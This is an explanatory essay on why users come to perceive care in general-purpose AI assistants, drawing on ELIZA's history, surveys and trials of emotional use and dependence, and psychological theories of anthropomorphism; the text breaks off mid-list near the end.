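# How a general-purpose AI assistant comes to be mistaken for a caring person

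## What does it mean to mistake an assistant for someone who cares?

A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot that a company offers for many tasks, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The search chats and homework helpers that other firms build on similar models also count. People open them to fix a spreadsheet or make sense of a tax form, and some come to feel that the program understands them, accepts them and is concerned for them. This feeling is called perceived care, and it can arise even though nobody sold the product as a source of care.

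Suppose a fifteen-year-old opens her school's homework helper on a Sunday evening and asks for help with the introduction to an essay on *Macbeth*. It suggests two changes. She pastes in a new version and says it is probably bad, because she fell out with her best friend on Friday and can't concentrate. The helper replies, "I'm so sorry, that sounds really painful. I'm here for you." It then suggests a tighter first sentence for the essay and offers to talk about the quarrel. She accepts and types for twenty minutes.

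Two organisations shaped that reply. The developer is the company that trained the language model, first on a large amount of text and then through post-training, which gives a model the manner and conduct of an assistant, including much of its warmth. The operator, in this case the school, puts the assistant in front of users. Operators usually write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. The school's might be a page about essay structure and not doing pupils' work for them, with a line about keeping an encouraging tone. OpenAI is both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT. When the roles are split, as they are at the school, the people who chose the product may never have checked how it responds to an upset pupil.

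A companion app, unlike a general-purpose assistant, is a chatbot designed and sold for friendship, romance or company. Character.AI and Replika are examples. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) describes how Replika's users can design an avatar, name it and specify whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. Someone who signs up for such an app knows it offers a companion, but the girl with the *Macbeth* essay signed up for help with her essay.

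### Three things "mistake" can mean

If an adult looked over her shoulder and said that she had mistaken the helper for someone who cares, the adult could mean any of these:

1. She believes that a person is typing the replies.
2. She knows that it is a program, and believes that the program has feelings for her.
3. She knows that it is a program and would deny, if anyone asked, that it feels anything. She responds as if it cared all the same: she confides in it, thanks it, and goes to bed comforted.

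Mistaking an assistant for someone who cares involves anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an act of interpretation in which people treat a system as if it had human-like understanding or concern, whether or not its workings justify that. The paper also borrows a distinction from psychology between two kinds of mental capacity that people attribute to things. Agency covers planning, self-control and communication, while experience covers feeling, pain and pleasure. A user can think an assistant is very good at planning and communicating and still deny that it feels anything.

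The differences matter in practice. A label stating that the user is chatting with an AI corrects someone who thought a person was typing, but the pupil already knew she was chatting with an AI.

Responding as if the program cared is also not clearly a mistake. A reader can cry over a novel without believing that its characters are real. The mistake, if there is one, begins when a person relies on the supposed concern. She might expect it to be there when she needs it, or take advice because it seems to come from somebody on her side.

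### Attachment without belief

Manoli and colleagues studied people who hold both attitudes at once. They surveyed 202 heavy users of chatbots, 101 of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, and then interviewed fifteen from each group. Participants had to have used the chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay, and through Facebook, Reddit and Discord. In the survey, which took a median of 40 minutes, respondents rated how much mind, sentience and personhood they saw in their chatbot, and what they felt towards it. The interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes. The lead researcher coded the transcripts for recurring themes, and a second author coded a tenth of them as a check.

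Only 8.9% of the ChatGPT users thought that any existing AI is already sentient, meaning capable of experiences such as happiness and suffering, compared with 27.7% of the Replika users. This question was about AI in general, so it is an imperfect guide to what people thought of their own chatbot, but their ratings of their own chatbot's sentience showed a similar pattern, averaging 2.14 for ChatGPT and 5.43 for Replika. Love also showed a large gap (2.44 against 6.61), but gratitude showed a smaller one, with ChatGPT users rating theirs at 6.74 and Replika users at 7.80. Gratitude towards something that one believes feels nothing may just be satisfaction with a good tool, but the survey results don't establish whether it is.

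Thirteen of the fifteen ChatGPT interviewees described it mainly as a productivity tool or personal assistant, yet about a third also found emotional support in it. A 35-year-old man admitted to "automatically treating ChatGPT as a person" although he knew what it was. A 25-year-old woman called it "something in-between" a tool and a human. A 23-year-old engineering student who felt isolated after moving to a new city used it like a counsellor and said that it knew how to talk to him. He doubted that it was alive, but he would still hesitate to delete the app because that would feel like "killing it".

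Manoli and colleagues call this pattern bounded personhood, meaning that someone is strongly attached to a chatbot but refuses to grant it "real" human qualities. It also appeared among Replika users. A 52-year-old man described himself as married to his Replika but said he was "not ready" to believe that it truly had thoughts and emotions. About half of the Replika interviewees, however, did credit their chatbots with genuine human qualities.

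Some of those who held back, like him, said they were not ready. Others feared becoming dependent and losing control of themselves, and some saw the relationship as one-sided because it served them and not the AI. The researchers suggest that the denial may also be convenient, since people can switch off a companion that is not a person and have no obligations to it. Most interviewees explained the contradiction by saying that the exchange felt real while it was going on, and the doubts came when they stopped to think about what they were talking to.

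The study's sample consists of volunteers who spend hours a week with a chatbot, and twelve of the fifteen ChatGPT interviewees were men. The researchers warn against treating the differences between the groups as facts about users in general. Because the study recruited people as chatbot users, it was also unlikely to find anyone who thought a person was typing. It therefore can't be used to estimate rates among other users, such as schoolchildren who use a chatbot for essays. It does show that attachment without belief is common among the heavy users interviewed, and that it occurs with an assistant that its maker sells for work and study.

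### ELIZA

People formed unplanned attachments to programs long before language models existed. In the early 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, a program people used through a typewriter connected to a distant computer. ELIZA is now famous as the first chatbot, but according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum intended it as a platform for research into conversation between humans and machines.

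Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained the method on the sentence "It seems that you hate me." The program scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. "You" is a keyword. Every keyword comes with a list of templates, and the program tries them until one fits. The one that fits here is

(0 YOU 0 ME)

in which each 0 stands for any number of words. It cuts the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule, attached to that template, builds the reply:

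(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

The program discards the first part, turns "you" into "I" and "me" into "you", puts the third part in place of the 3, and adds the stock opening. The typewriter prints "What makes you think I hate you". The procedure doesn't depend on what "hate" means, and it would have handled "admire" or a nonsense verb the same way.

When a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints an empty remark or returns to something from earlier in the conversation. Returning to an earlier topic can look like insight. In Weizenbaum's published sample conversation, a young woman types near the start that her boyfriend made her come there. Much later she types only "Bullies," and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. "Bullies" contained no keyword, so the program used a reworked copy of her earlier sentence that it had stored.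 Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, pointed out that this last reply is the only one in the conversation with any real link to what came before the previous input. Readers supply any other continuity they find there.

In the same conversation, the woman types that her boyfriend says she is depressed much of the time, and the program prints "I am sorry to hear you are depressed". The script also had a template for this reply. If a user wrote "I am" followed by "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick", the program could print "I am sorry to hear you are" and add the user's word.

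That script, known as DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who, in the style of Carl Rogers, reflects patients' words back to them. Weizenbaum chose the setting because a therapist can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a purpose in saying so, rather than that he is ignorant of boats. Weizenbaum argued that speakers supply this assumption themselves, and that it helps them keep a "sense of being heard and understood".

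Weizenbaum's reports of users cover more than one kind of mistake. In 1966 he wrote that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. The following year he told the story that later writers have repeated most. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as evidence of how well the program kept up its illusion, but she may have wanted privacy for the same reason people want it for a diary, without believing that the program had feelings. On the facts he gives, she resembles the engineering student more than anyone who was fooled.

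Weizenbaum's language was harsher by 1976, when he wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that very short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) reproduces the passage.

Later writers named the phenomenon the ELIZA effect. Freire and colleagues define it as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. For ELIZA itself, it is safer to call this a *claimed* tendency, because the early record is thin. The Eliza Archaeology project has searched MIT's records for the secretary and cannot identify her. Its members have discussed whether the people in Weizenbaum's accounts were fictional or composites, although they conclude that a secretary did use the program. They also found that someone edited the famous conversation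 before publication. The young woman hopes to get along with her father in a version from March 1965, but with her mother in the published one.

Transcripts of real sessions are even scarcer. Team ELIZA's *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* describes a set of printouts from a 1960s experiment, the only ones the team knows of. Newcomers to DOCTOR were also told beforehand to imagine a problem of the kind one takes to a psychiatrist, pretend to be talking to one, and never leave the role. People who follow such instructions will look like believers whatever they believe. The effect is still possible, even likely, but the stories from MIT cannot establish it. The interviews with ChatGPT users are better evidence, despite their limits.

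ELIZA is also a limited guide to current assistants. Weizenbaum observed that its replies deteriorated quickly once a user left the role, and that users would not maintain the illusion no matter what it said. Current assistants seldom break the illusion this way, because their replies stay appropriate when the subject changes from *Macbeth* to a quarrel. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever, whom Freire and colleagues discuss, see a real difference between the two, since the impression of dealing with an agent soon fades with ELIZA but persists with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that an impression can last without being correct. Better replies might just make the ELIZA effect stronger.

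### What the user has to go on

People disagree about whether an AI system could have anything like care, partly because there is no agreed theory of consciousness. Most experts doubt that present systems have experiences. In a 2020 survey that Freire and colleagues cite, 82% of professional philosophers rejected the idea or leaned against it. Experts are much less sure about future systems. The narrower question for the pupil is whether her evidence justifies concluding that the helper cares about her.

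When a friend says "I'm here for you", the pupil can judge the words by what the friend has done before and what keeping the promise would require. With the homework helper, she has little to go on except the wording and how well it fits her situation. ELIZA's line about being sorry shows that a process containing nothing like sorrow can produce a sentence of sympathy. A language model is far more elaborate than a list of templates, and the close fit between its reply and her situation is good evidence that it handles language well. That fit is weak evidence of concern, because a developer can train a model to write such sentences whether or not the model has any concern for the reader.

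## How does a task conversation become a personal one?

The pupil who told her homework helper about a quarrel did something fairly common. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 adults, representative of the UK census, before the trial of AI companionship reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the previous year, 33% had turned to AI for company, sociable conversation or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. The odds fell by about 2% with each year of age, so at sixty they were a little under half those at twenty. Heavy users of AI were eleven times as likely as others to have used it this way.

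Most respondents who used AI for company or support used products not sold as companions. Kirk and colleagues report that 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and 5% used AI designed for companionship. Only 33% of all respondents had used AI for these purposes, so the 68% can't be a share of the whole sample and is most likely a share of that third. If so, about 22% of the whole sample had turned to a general-purpose assistant for company or support, and fewer than 2% to a companion app.

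Results for American adults are similar. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, cite a nationally representative survey in which around 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support. Kirk and colleagues mention reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers use AI companions, but in a discussion of services such as Replika and Snapchat's My AI, so the figure is a poor guide to how many pupils confide in a homework helper.

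### Three per cent of conversations

The companies that run the assistants count conversations instead of people, and their numbers look much smaller. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) began with about 4.5 million conversations and excluded those in which people were producing content, such as stories and blog posts. An automated classifier then identified 131,484 conversations, or 2.9%, as "affective", meaning personal exchanges that people enter out of an emotional or psychological need. Most were requests for coaching or advice about relationships with other people. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Shi and colleagues, citing OpenAI's research, put the share for ChatGPT at roughly 3%.

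The 2.9% includes people who may have wanted only advice on a career move. It may also miss people like the pupil, because a classifier that labels whole conversations could easily label hers as essay writing, although she spent twenty minutes of it on her friend. A newer count by Anthropic, from March and April 2026, found about 38,000 requests for personal guidance among 639,000 conversations, or 6%. This count covered anyone asking what to do in their personal life, including about money and legal trouble, so it doesn't show that the share has doubled.

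A third of adults can have used AI this way in a year even if only 3% of conversations are emotional, because the company's percentage doesn't show how many people had those conversations. If a hundred people each have ten conversations with an assistant in a week, 3% of the total is thirty conversations. Those could come from thirty people who had one each, or from three people who had nothing but emotional conversations all week. Over a year, people who confide only occasionally also have many more chances to do it once.

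OpenAI's data suggest that both kinds of user exist. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) used automated classifiers to look for signs such as seeking support or expressing affection in the voice conversations of about 6,000 very heavy users. Most of them almost never showed a given sign, but the top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so if one in a hundred had an emotional conversation in a given week, that would be over four million people.

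### From the task to the return visit

Shi and colleagues argue that much of this emotional use begins by accident. They compare it to a friendship at work, where two people collaborate on something, one of them mentions a private worry, the other responds warmly, and they become closer without either having planned it. With an assistant, the path has five steps:

1. The user brings a task.
2. While explaining the task, the user discloses something personal. A worker who wants help with a tense email complains about the colleague it is for, or a patient preparing questions for a doctor admits to being frightened.
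3. The assistant responds to the disclosure as well as the task. It may validate the feeling, suggest another way of seeing the situation, or propose a way to cope.
4. The user revises a belief. Someone who thought of the assistant as a writing tool now thinks it can also give comfort.
5. The next time something goes wrong, the user is more likely to return to the assistant, and less likely to go to a person.

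Shi and colleagues call the last two steps path dependence, a term from decision research for how earlier choices shape later ones. They expect the effect to be stronger with an assistant than with a colleague. A colleague is sometimes busy or tired, and confiding in one risks embarrassment or becoming a burden. An assistant is available at midnight, when the people a user might call are asleep, and straight after an argument with one of them.

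The pupil had completed the first three steps by Sunday evening. Suppose her friend ignores her at lunch on Tuesday. Before the weekend, she would have told her older sister. Now she also remembers that the homework helper was kind about it, and it is already open on her laptop for French. If she types about lunch before she types about French, she has completed the path, and her sister may never learn about the quarrel. This can happen even if the girl is not isolated or looking for a companion.

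A conversation can turn personal sooner in a search chat, because the query itself may be personal. Suppose a man asks one at eleven at night how long biopsy results usually take. It gives him a range of days and adds that waiting can be very stressful. There is a text box under the answer, which a page of links would not have, and he types that he hasn't told his wife about the appointment. He may open the search chat again the next night with nothing to look up, or his result may come back clear and he may use it only for searching from then on.

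That second ending may be the usual one. Phang and colleagues tracked how often the emotional signs appeared from day to day among their heavy voice users. For those with at least fourteen days of use, the signs generally held steady or declined, though they increased for a small minority. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT's behaviour or events in those people's lives caused the increase. Anthropic likewise reports that long coaching or counselling conversations "occasionally" turn into companionship that the user did not come for.

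### How members of an AI-relationship forum say it began

Shi and colleagues draw their main evidence for accidental beginnings from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members where people discuss their relationships with AI. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) examines the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, labeled each post on nineteen points, such as the product involved and the stage of the relationship.

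In 10.2% of the posts, the relationship had begun unintentionally, and in 6.5% the writer had gone looking for one. In 6.6%, it started with using the AI for productivity. Although the forum is devoted to AI partners, the product people mentioned most was ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, at 36.7%, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI.

These percentages are less conclusive than they look. They correspond to about 154 posts with an accidental beginning and 98 with a deliberate one, and most posts fall into neither group. Pataranutaporn and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5-nano, repeat the labelling. For questions with a single answer, the correlation between the two models' labels was 0.516, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Where a post could have several labels, the two sets overlapped by about half. That much disagreement could shrink or widen the 56-post gap between accidental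 and deliberate beginnings.

The sample has other problems. Members chose to join, the researchers could obtain only the top-ranked posts, and one enthusiastic member may have written several of them. Replika users have their own forum, which may help explain why companion apps seldom appear in this one. People who expect strangers to disapprove may also prefer to remember the relationship as unplanned. Most importantly, everyone in the forum had already formed a relationship with an AI, so their posts cannot show how many people confided in an assistant once, found it pleasant enough, and went back to using it for tasks.

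### Testing the revised belief

The later steps are easier to test, because researchers can assign people to have a conversation and question them before and after it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such experiments by the same group. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to five minutes of text chat with one or the other, regardless of their preference. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The researchers instructed both the AI and the human listeners to be supportive and empathetic, and participants knew which they were talking to. The final analysis covered 944 people.

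After talking with an AI for five minutes, people rated the emotional support it could give about one point higher on a seven-point scale. Those who had asked for a human now rated the AI about as highly as those who had asked for an AI had rated it beforehand. This is good evidence for the fourth step, even for people who had not initially wanted an AI's sympathy. However, only people who had asked for an AI generally rated the conversation above one with a human stranger.

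The researchers then asked participants whether they would choose an AI or a human stranger next time. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that talking to an AI makes people more likely to choose one again. But the group sizes they report show that most of the gap came from the human conversations. Among people assigned to an AI, about 68% had preferred an AI at the start, so the group's overall preference barely changed. Among those assigned to a person, who found the stranger less judgmental than they had feared, preference for an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%.

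A stranger is also a weak comparison, because the pupil would be choosing between the helper and her sister. Because these participants came to discuss an emotional experience, the experiments can't show how often a task conversation becomes a personal one.

### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The trial enrolled 2,539 American adults through CloudResearch, a site that recruits people for paid studies. After dropouts and exclusions, mostly for missed daily tasks or surveys, 981 remained. Their average age was about 40, nearly half already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week, and around 70% had never used a companion app.

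Each participant received a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, each combining one of three ways of talking with one of three kinds of topic. Some participants typed, while others spoke with either a "neutral" or an "engaging" voice. System prompts instructed the neutral voice to be formal and efficient, and the engaging voice to be spirited and to express feelings openly.

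The study divided participants into three groups by topic. One group received a personal prompt each day, such as a request for help reflecting on what they were most grateful for. Another received non-personal prompts, such as requests for budgeting ideas or a three-day Paris itinerary. The third could discuss anything. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot.

The researchers used questionnaires to measure four outcomes: loneliness, contact with other people, problematic use (for example, losing sleep over the chatbot or failing to cut down) and emotional dependence. For emotional dependence, participants rated statements such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The average after the first week was 1.45, so most people disagreed with most of the statements.

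Over the month, participants as a whole became very slightly less lonely and had slightly less contact with other people. The study had no comparison group that didn't chat, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT contributed to either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

People who spent more time with the chatbot did worse on all four measures. They were lonelier, saw less of others, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. The differences were small. An increase in daily time of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people vary) went with a tenth of a point more on the dependence scale. Participants chose how long to stay beyond the five-minute minimum, so lonely people may have stayed longer.

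People who typed were slightly lonelier and more dependent than people who used either voice for the same amount of time. Text conversations also contained more disclosure and more emotional content. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private, particularly in public places. Among heavy users, however, those who used the neutral voice reported more problematic use and less contact with others than those who typed. Homework helpers and search chats work mainly through text, so the result gives no reason to think that the lack of a human-sounding voice protects their users.

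### Whom people would confide in

Before and after the month, participants also said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". They could pick a chatbot, a person online, a person face to face, or no preference, and they could pick more than one. Shi and colleagues analysed the answers:

| Topics assigned | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
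|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After a month of personal conversations, the share who would choose an AI had risen by 11.6 percentage points, and the share who would choose a person had fallen by 10.3. (The June paper gives these as "11.6%" and "10.3%", which could be mistaken for relative changes. The relative changes were a rise of more than a third and a fall of about an eighth.) Non-personal conversations left both shares almost unchanged. Participants could give several answers, so choosing an AI did not rule out choosing a person, and nearly three quarters of the personal group still chose a person at the end.

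The lack of a group without a chatbot matters less here. All three groups used ChatGPT through the same weeks, so the time of year cannot easily explain why only two of them changed. A different weakness is that the groups already differed before the month began (first column of figures), when 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. That is a large gap for randomly assigned groups of roughly 330 people. Uneven dropout might account for it, if people who disliked telling a chatbot about their lives were more likely to leave the personal group. The analysis adjusts for each person's starting answer, but not for the loss of the people who left.

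The open-ended group comes closest to everyday use. An automated classifier labeled only 9.6% of the group's conversations as emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group, but participants' preference for an AI rose almost as much. That fits the idea that a few personal exchanges among many ordinary ones are enough to change what people think an assistant is for. The open-ended group's shift away from people was smaller and did not differ reliably from the non-personal group's.

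The results from the non-personal group are harder to reconcile with the theory. Its members were given a practical subject every day for four weeks and were told they could change it. If task conversations easily become personal, some of these should have, but the classifier found a negligible share of emotional support among them. One possible explanation is that the tasks weren't the participants' own. Someone planning a dinner party that a stranger made up has little reason to mention their marriage, but someone writing an apology to their husband can hardly avoid it. The trial therefore doesn't refute the idea that tasks can lead to disclosure, but it suggests that this depends on the task involving the user's own life.

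Across the whole sample, people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to pick an AI at the end, and so were people who shared their problems more often. How often the chatbot asked for personal information made no clear difference. These are correlations, and someone who already likes confiding in an AI will share more problems and get more sympathetic replies. People also reported only what they would do, and nobody recorded whom they actually talked to.

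### The heavy users who kept to practical topics

One result from the trial seems to contradict the rest. Among people who used ChatGPT for longer each day, those in the non-personal group became more emotionally dependent than those in the open-ended group. An increase of one standard deviation in daily time was associated with a rise in dependence that was 0.05 points larger in the non-personal group. Non-personal topics did not change whom people chose to confide in, but heavy users who discussed them had the steepest rise in dependence.

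Part of the conflict arises because the researchers measured both whether people would choose an AI as a confidant and whether they depended on a chatbot, which are different things. A man who drafts every report with ChatGPT could agree that he always needs it to be available and still take his marriage troubles to his brother. Fang and colleagues similarly raise the possibility of a "cognitive dependence", in which people come to rely on the chatbot for decisions and problem-solving and perhaps lose confidence in their own. Their figures on social contact give this some support, since longer use was associated with a smaller loss of contact in the non-personal group than in the open-ended one. At average levels of use, people assigned personal topics were slightly less dependent than the open-ended group, although they had moved furthest towards choosing an AI as a confidant.

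The two findings also differ in strength. The researchers assigned topics at random, so comparing the groups' shift in confidants is fair, apart from the dropout. But they did not assign heavy use, so people who chose to spend far more than five minutes a day on budgeting and icebreaker questions may have been unusual from the start. The researchers also did not measure dependence until after a week of chatting.

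Cognitive dependence doesn't explain everything, however. Fang and colleagues adapted their scale from one about dependence on other people, and one of its statements is about feeling "an unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot distances itself. Someone who just needs help with reports would have little reason to agree with that. Researchers would need the heavy practical users' answers to each statement, along with their choice of confidant, to tell whether they were attached or merely reliant. If they were attached, people could become emotionally dependent on an assistant without confiding in it, and the path that Shi and colleagues describe would be only one of several.

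### When people confide on instruction

A smaller study by researchers at Microsoft and two universities did include a comparison group. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) followed 149 people for five weeks in the summer of 2024. Sixty kept using the internet and AI as usual. The other 89 each received an account with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi and had to use it for at least ten minutes a day on social and emotional matters. The suggested uses included talking through a difficult relationship, stress about work or money, or a physical symptom, and trying to build a friendship with the AI.

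Each week, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt attached to the AI. After adjusting for changes in the comparison group, Chandra and colleagues found that attachment rose by 33 percentage points among the people who had to confide, and their sense that the AI was empathetic rose by 26 points. By the end, they were also more comfortable asking it for personal help and talking to it about their health.

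These effects are much larger than any in the MIT and OpenAI trial, but the studies differ too much for a direct comparison. The Microsoft researchers deliberately favoured lonely people when choosing participants, and more than half of the active group reported a mental health condition. About a quarter of the participants dropped out. The active group rated the assistant they had been using, while the comparison group rated AI in general. Telling people to try to befriend a chatbot, then asking them every week whether they feel attached to it, may also encourage them to say yes.

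The study does not show how a task conversation becomes personal by accident, because participants were told to confide in the assistant instead of starting with a task. It does provide evidence about people who already confide in one. A few weeks of regular confiding were enough for many users of the four assistants to report an attachment, even though at least three of the assistants were sold mainly for other purposes.

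## Why do people sense care in a program they know is a program?

Chandra and colleagues asked people to confide in a chatbot for five weeks, and many became attached to it even though they knew it was a program. Psychologists were trying to explain responses like this long before language models existed. Their explanations differ on whether such knowledge should weaken the response, make no difference to it, or even help cause it.

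### People as the readiest model

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three causes of anthropomorphism. People know more about people than about anything else, so when they meet something unfamiliar, they first assume it has human motives and correct the guess later if they know better. They also want to predict what things around them will do, and assuming that a thing has intentions is a quick way to do that. Finally, they want company, and may look for it in objects and animals when they lack it.

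These causes lead to different predictions about when an assistant will seem human. If the main cause is that users apply their knowledge of people to the program, an engineer who builds language models should see less of a person in one than a schoolgirl does, at least when the engineer stops to think. If the main cause is the wish to predict what the assistant will do, an erratic assistant should seem more human than a dependable one. If it is the wish for company, the same assistant should seem more human on an empty evening than on a busy one.

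Freire and colleagues review an evolutionary reason for guessing "person" too often. Mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does little harm, but someone who misses a real predator may die. Even moving shapes can prompt the guess. People who watched a classic animation of triangles and circles described a chase, with fear and an escape. Language is a stronger cue than movement because, until recently, only people could produce it at length and to the point. Descartes thought the only reliable outward sign of thought was the ability to reply aptly in endlessly varied situations.

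Freire and colleagues call the result "linguistic pareidolia". Pareidolia is seeing a face in a cloud, and the viewer still sees the face after remembering that it is a cloud. Similarly, the engineering student who doubted that ChatGPT was alive still felt that deleting it would be like killing it. This is an analogy and has not been tested as a mechanism.

Some evidence suggests that talking to a warm AI can change people's impression that AI is conscious more than their belief that it is. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, some participants talked to a model altered to be warm and personal, and others to one altered to keep its distance. At the end, the first group scored 11 percentage points higher on whether AI *seems* conscious, but only about 5 points higher on whether it *is* conscious and has feelings. Most participants still believed that it isn't.

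### Politeness to a desktop computer

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, who studied communication at Stanford University, thought that people's beliefs about a computer have very little effect on whether they respond to it socially. In their theory, known as Computers Are Social Actors, people apply social rules to computers automatically and without noticing. Human brains evolved in a world where anything that behaved socially was alive, so a computer that gives a social cue triggers the same response. They claimed this was true of everyone, including people with long experience of computers.

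Their best-known evidence is a 1994 experiment on politeness, described in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023). A computer showed each participant twenty facts about American culture, gave a twelve-question test, told everyone they had got eight answers right, and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, half on the same machine and half on an identical one in the next room.

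People usually soften their criticism when they give it to someone's face. Nass and his colleagues found that people did the same with a computer. Those who rated it on the machine itself gave it 5.6 on average, while those who rated it in the next room gave it 4.5. But each group had only ten people. When Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people from a Dutch university's volunteer pool, both groups gave the computer 5.7.

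Heyselaar concludes that people treat a technology as a social actor only while it is new, and expects the effect to disappear for chatbots and robots within a generation. The result has other possible explanations. The original difference may have been a fluke, as large effects in tiny samples often are. Heyselaar also suggests that people in 2022 may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite to both. Both new groups gave roughly the same score as the polite group in 1994, which fits this explanation, but students in another country thirty years later might have given that score for many other reasons.

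The failed replication is a serious problem for the claim that the response is automatic and universal. It is much weaker evidence about assistants, because the original researchers had removed nearly every human cue from their program to make the result more striking. The program called itself "this computer", never "I", and mentioned no emotions, whereas the homework helper told the pupil that it was so sorry and was there for her.

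If novelty were the whole explanation, people should also become less sociable towards an assistant as they get used to it. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. Participants' sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 percentage points a week, whichever version they had. But when offered the chance to say goodbye to it at the end, which took extra time, 44% accepted. Their odds of accepting were about twice those of people who had talked to the AI only once, a month earlier. This difference is only suggestive because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the long or the short study, and a month is short compared with Heyselaar's thirty years.

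### Comfort from something that cannot judge

Research that separates agency from experience has consistently found that people think AI is much less capable of feeling than humans are. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) argue in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* that this low expectation is a reason AI's support works.

Researchers first asked 199 employed Americans what they expected of people and of AI in general. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the human capacity for empathy at 6.41 and AI's at 2.69. They also thought AI was much less likely than people to judge anyone harshly (3.76 versus 6.20).

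In the first of six experiments, 600 people imagined working in a university bookshop and arriving late because of roadworks. They listened to a recording of their supervisor being rude about it, then wrote about what had happened. Some believed they were writing to a coworker and others to an AI system. All heard the same recorded message of support in return. Those who thought it came from an AI worried less about what the supporter thought of them (3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale) and were less anxious (3.19 against 3.73). In the second experiment, a stranger from a support hotline had no advantage over the coworker.

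These two experiments date from 2021, before ChatGPT, when participants may have understood "an AI system" quite differently than people do now. But people also feared judgment less from the AI in 2023, when they described a bad encounter of their own to a real person or a real chatbot. In later experiments, the AI's empathy exceeded people's expectations by more than a person's did, which made its support seem more effective.

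If Raveendhran and Foulk are right, people find the program comforting partly because they know it has no feelings. The pupil can tell the helper that she behaved badly towards her friend, knowing it won't think less of her. The pleasant surprise may not last, since people will expect more of an assistant that has repeatedly surprised them, and the researchers acknowledge that expectations may shift. They also tested only minor slights and measured the effects immediately afterwards. Above all, relief at not being judged is different from a sense of being cared for, which needs a further explanation.

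### How a text can make someone feel understood

Psychologists study a feeling much like perceived care, which they call perceived responsiveness. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured it by having participants talk with a chatbot and then rate how far it had made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. All six ratings are about the effect on the user, so someone could give the top rating for "cared for" and still deny, without contradiction, that the chatbot cares about anything.

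People usually need more than attention to sense that another person cares. In *Feeling Heard*, a study of listening at work, employees reported that an attentive manner mattered but was usually not enough. They felt heard when the listener made a reasonable attempt to meet the need behind what they had said. A current assistant can often make that attempt in one reply, while ELIZA could only repeat the user's words back.

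*How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how users understand the empathy they perceive in chatbots. The researchers interviewed 21 American adults over Zoom in the summer of 2025. Each had felt empathy from a chatbot at least once. All used ChatGPT, and all listed therapy or companionship among their uses, usually alongside others such as generating ideas. The researchers asked what empathy meant to them in general and then what it meant coming from an AI, and coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

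The participants' definitions of empathy had five components:

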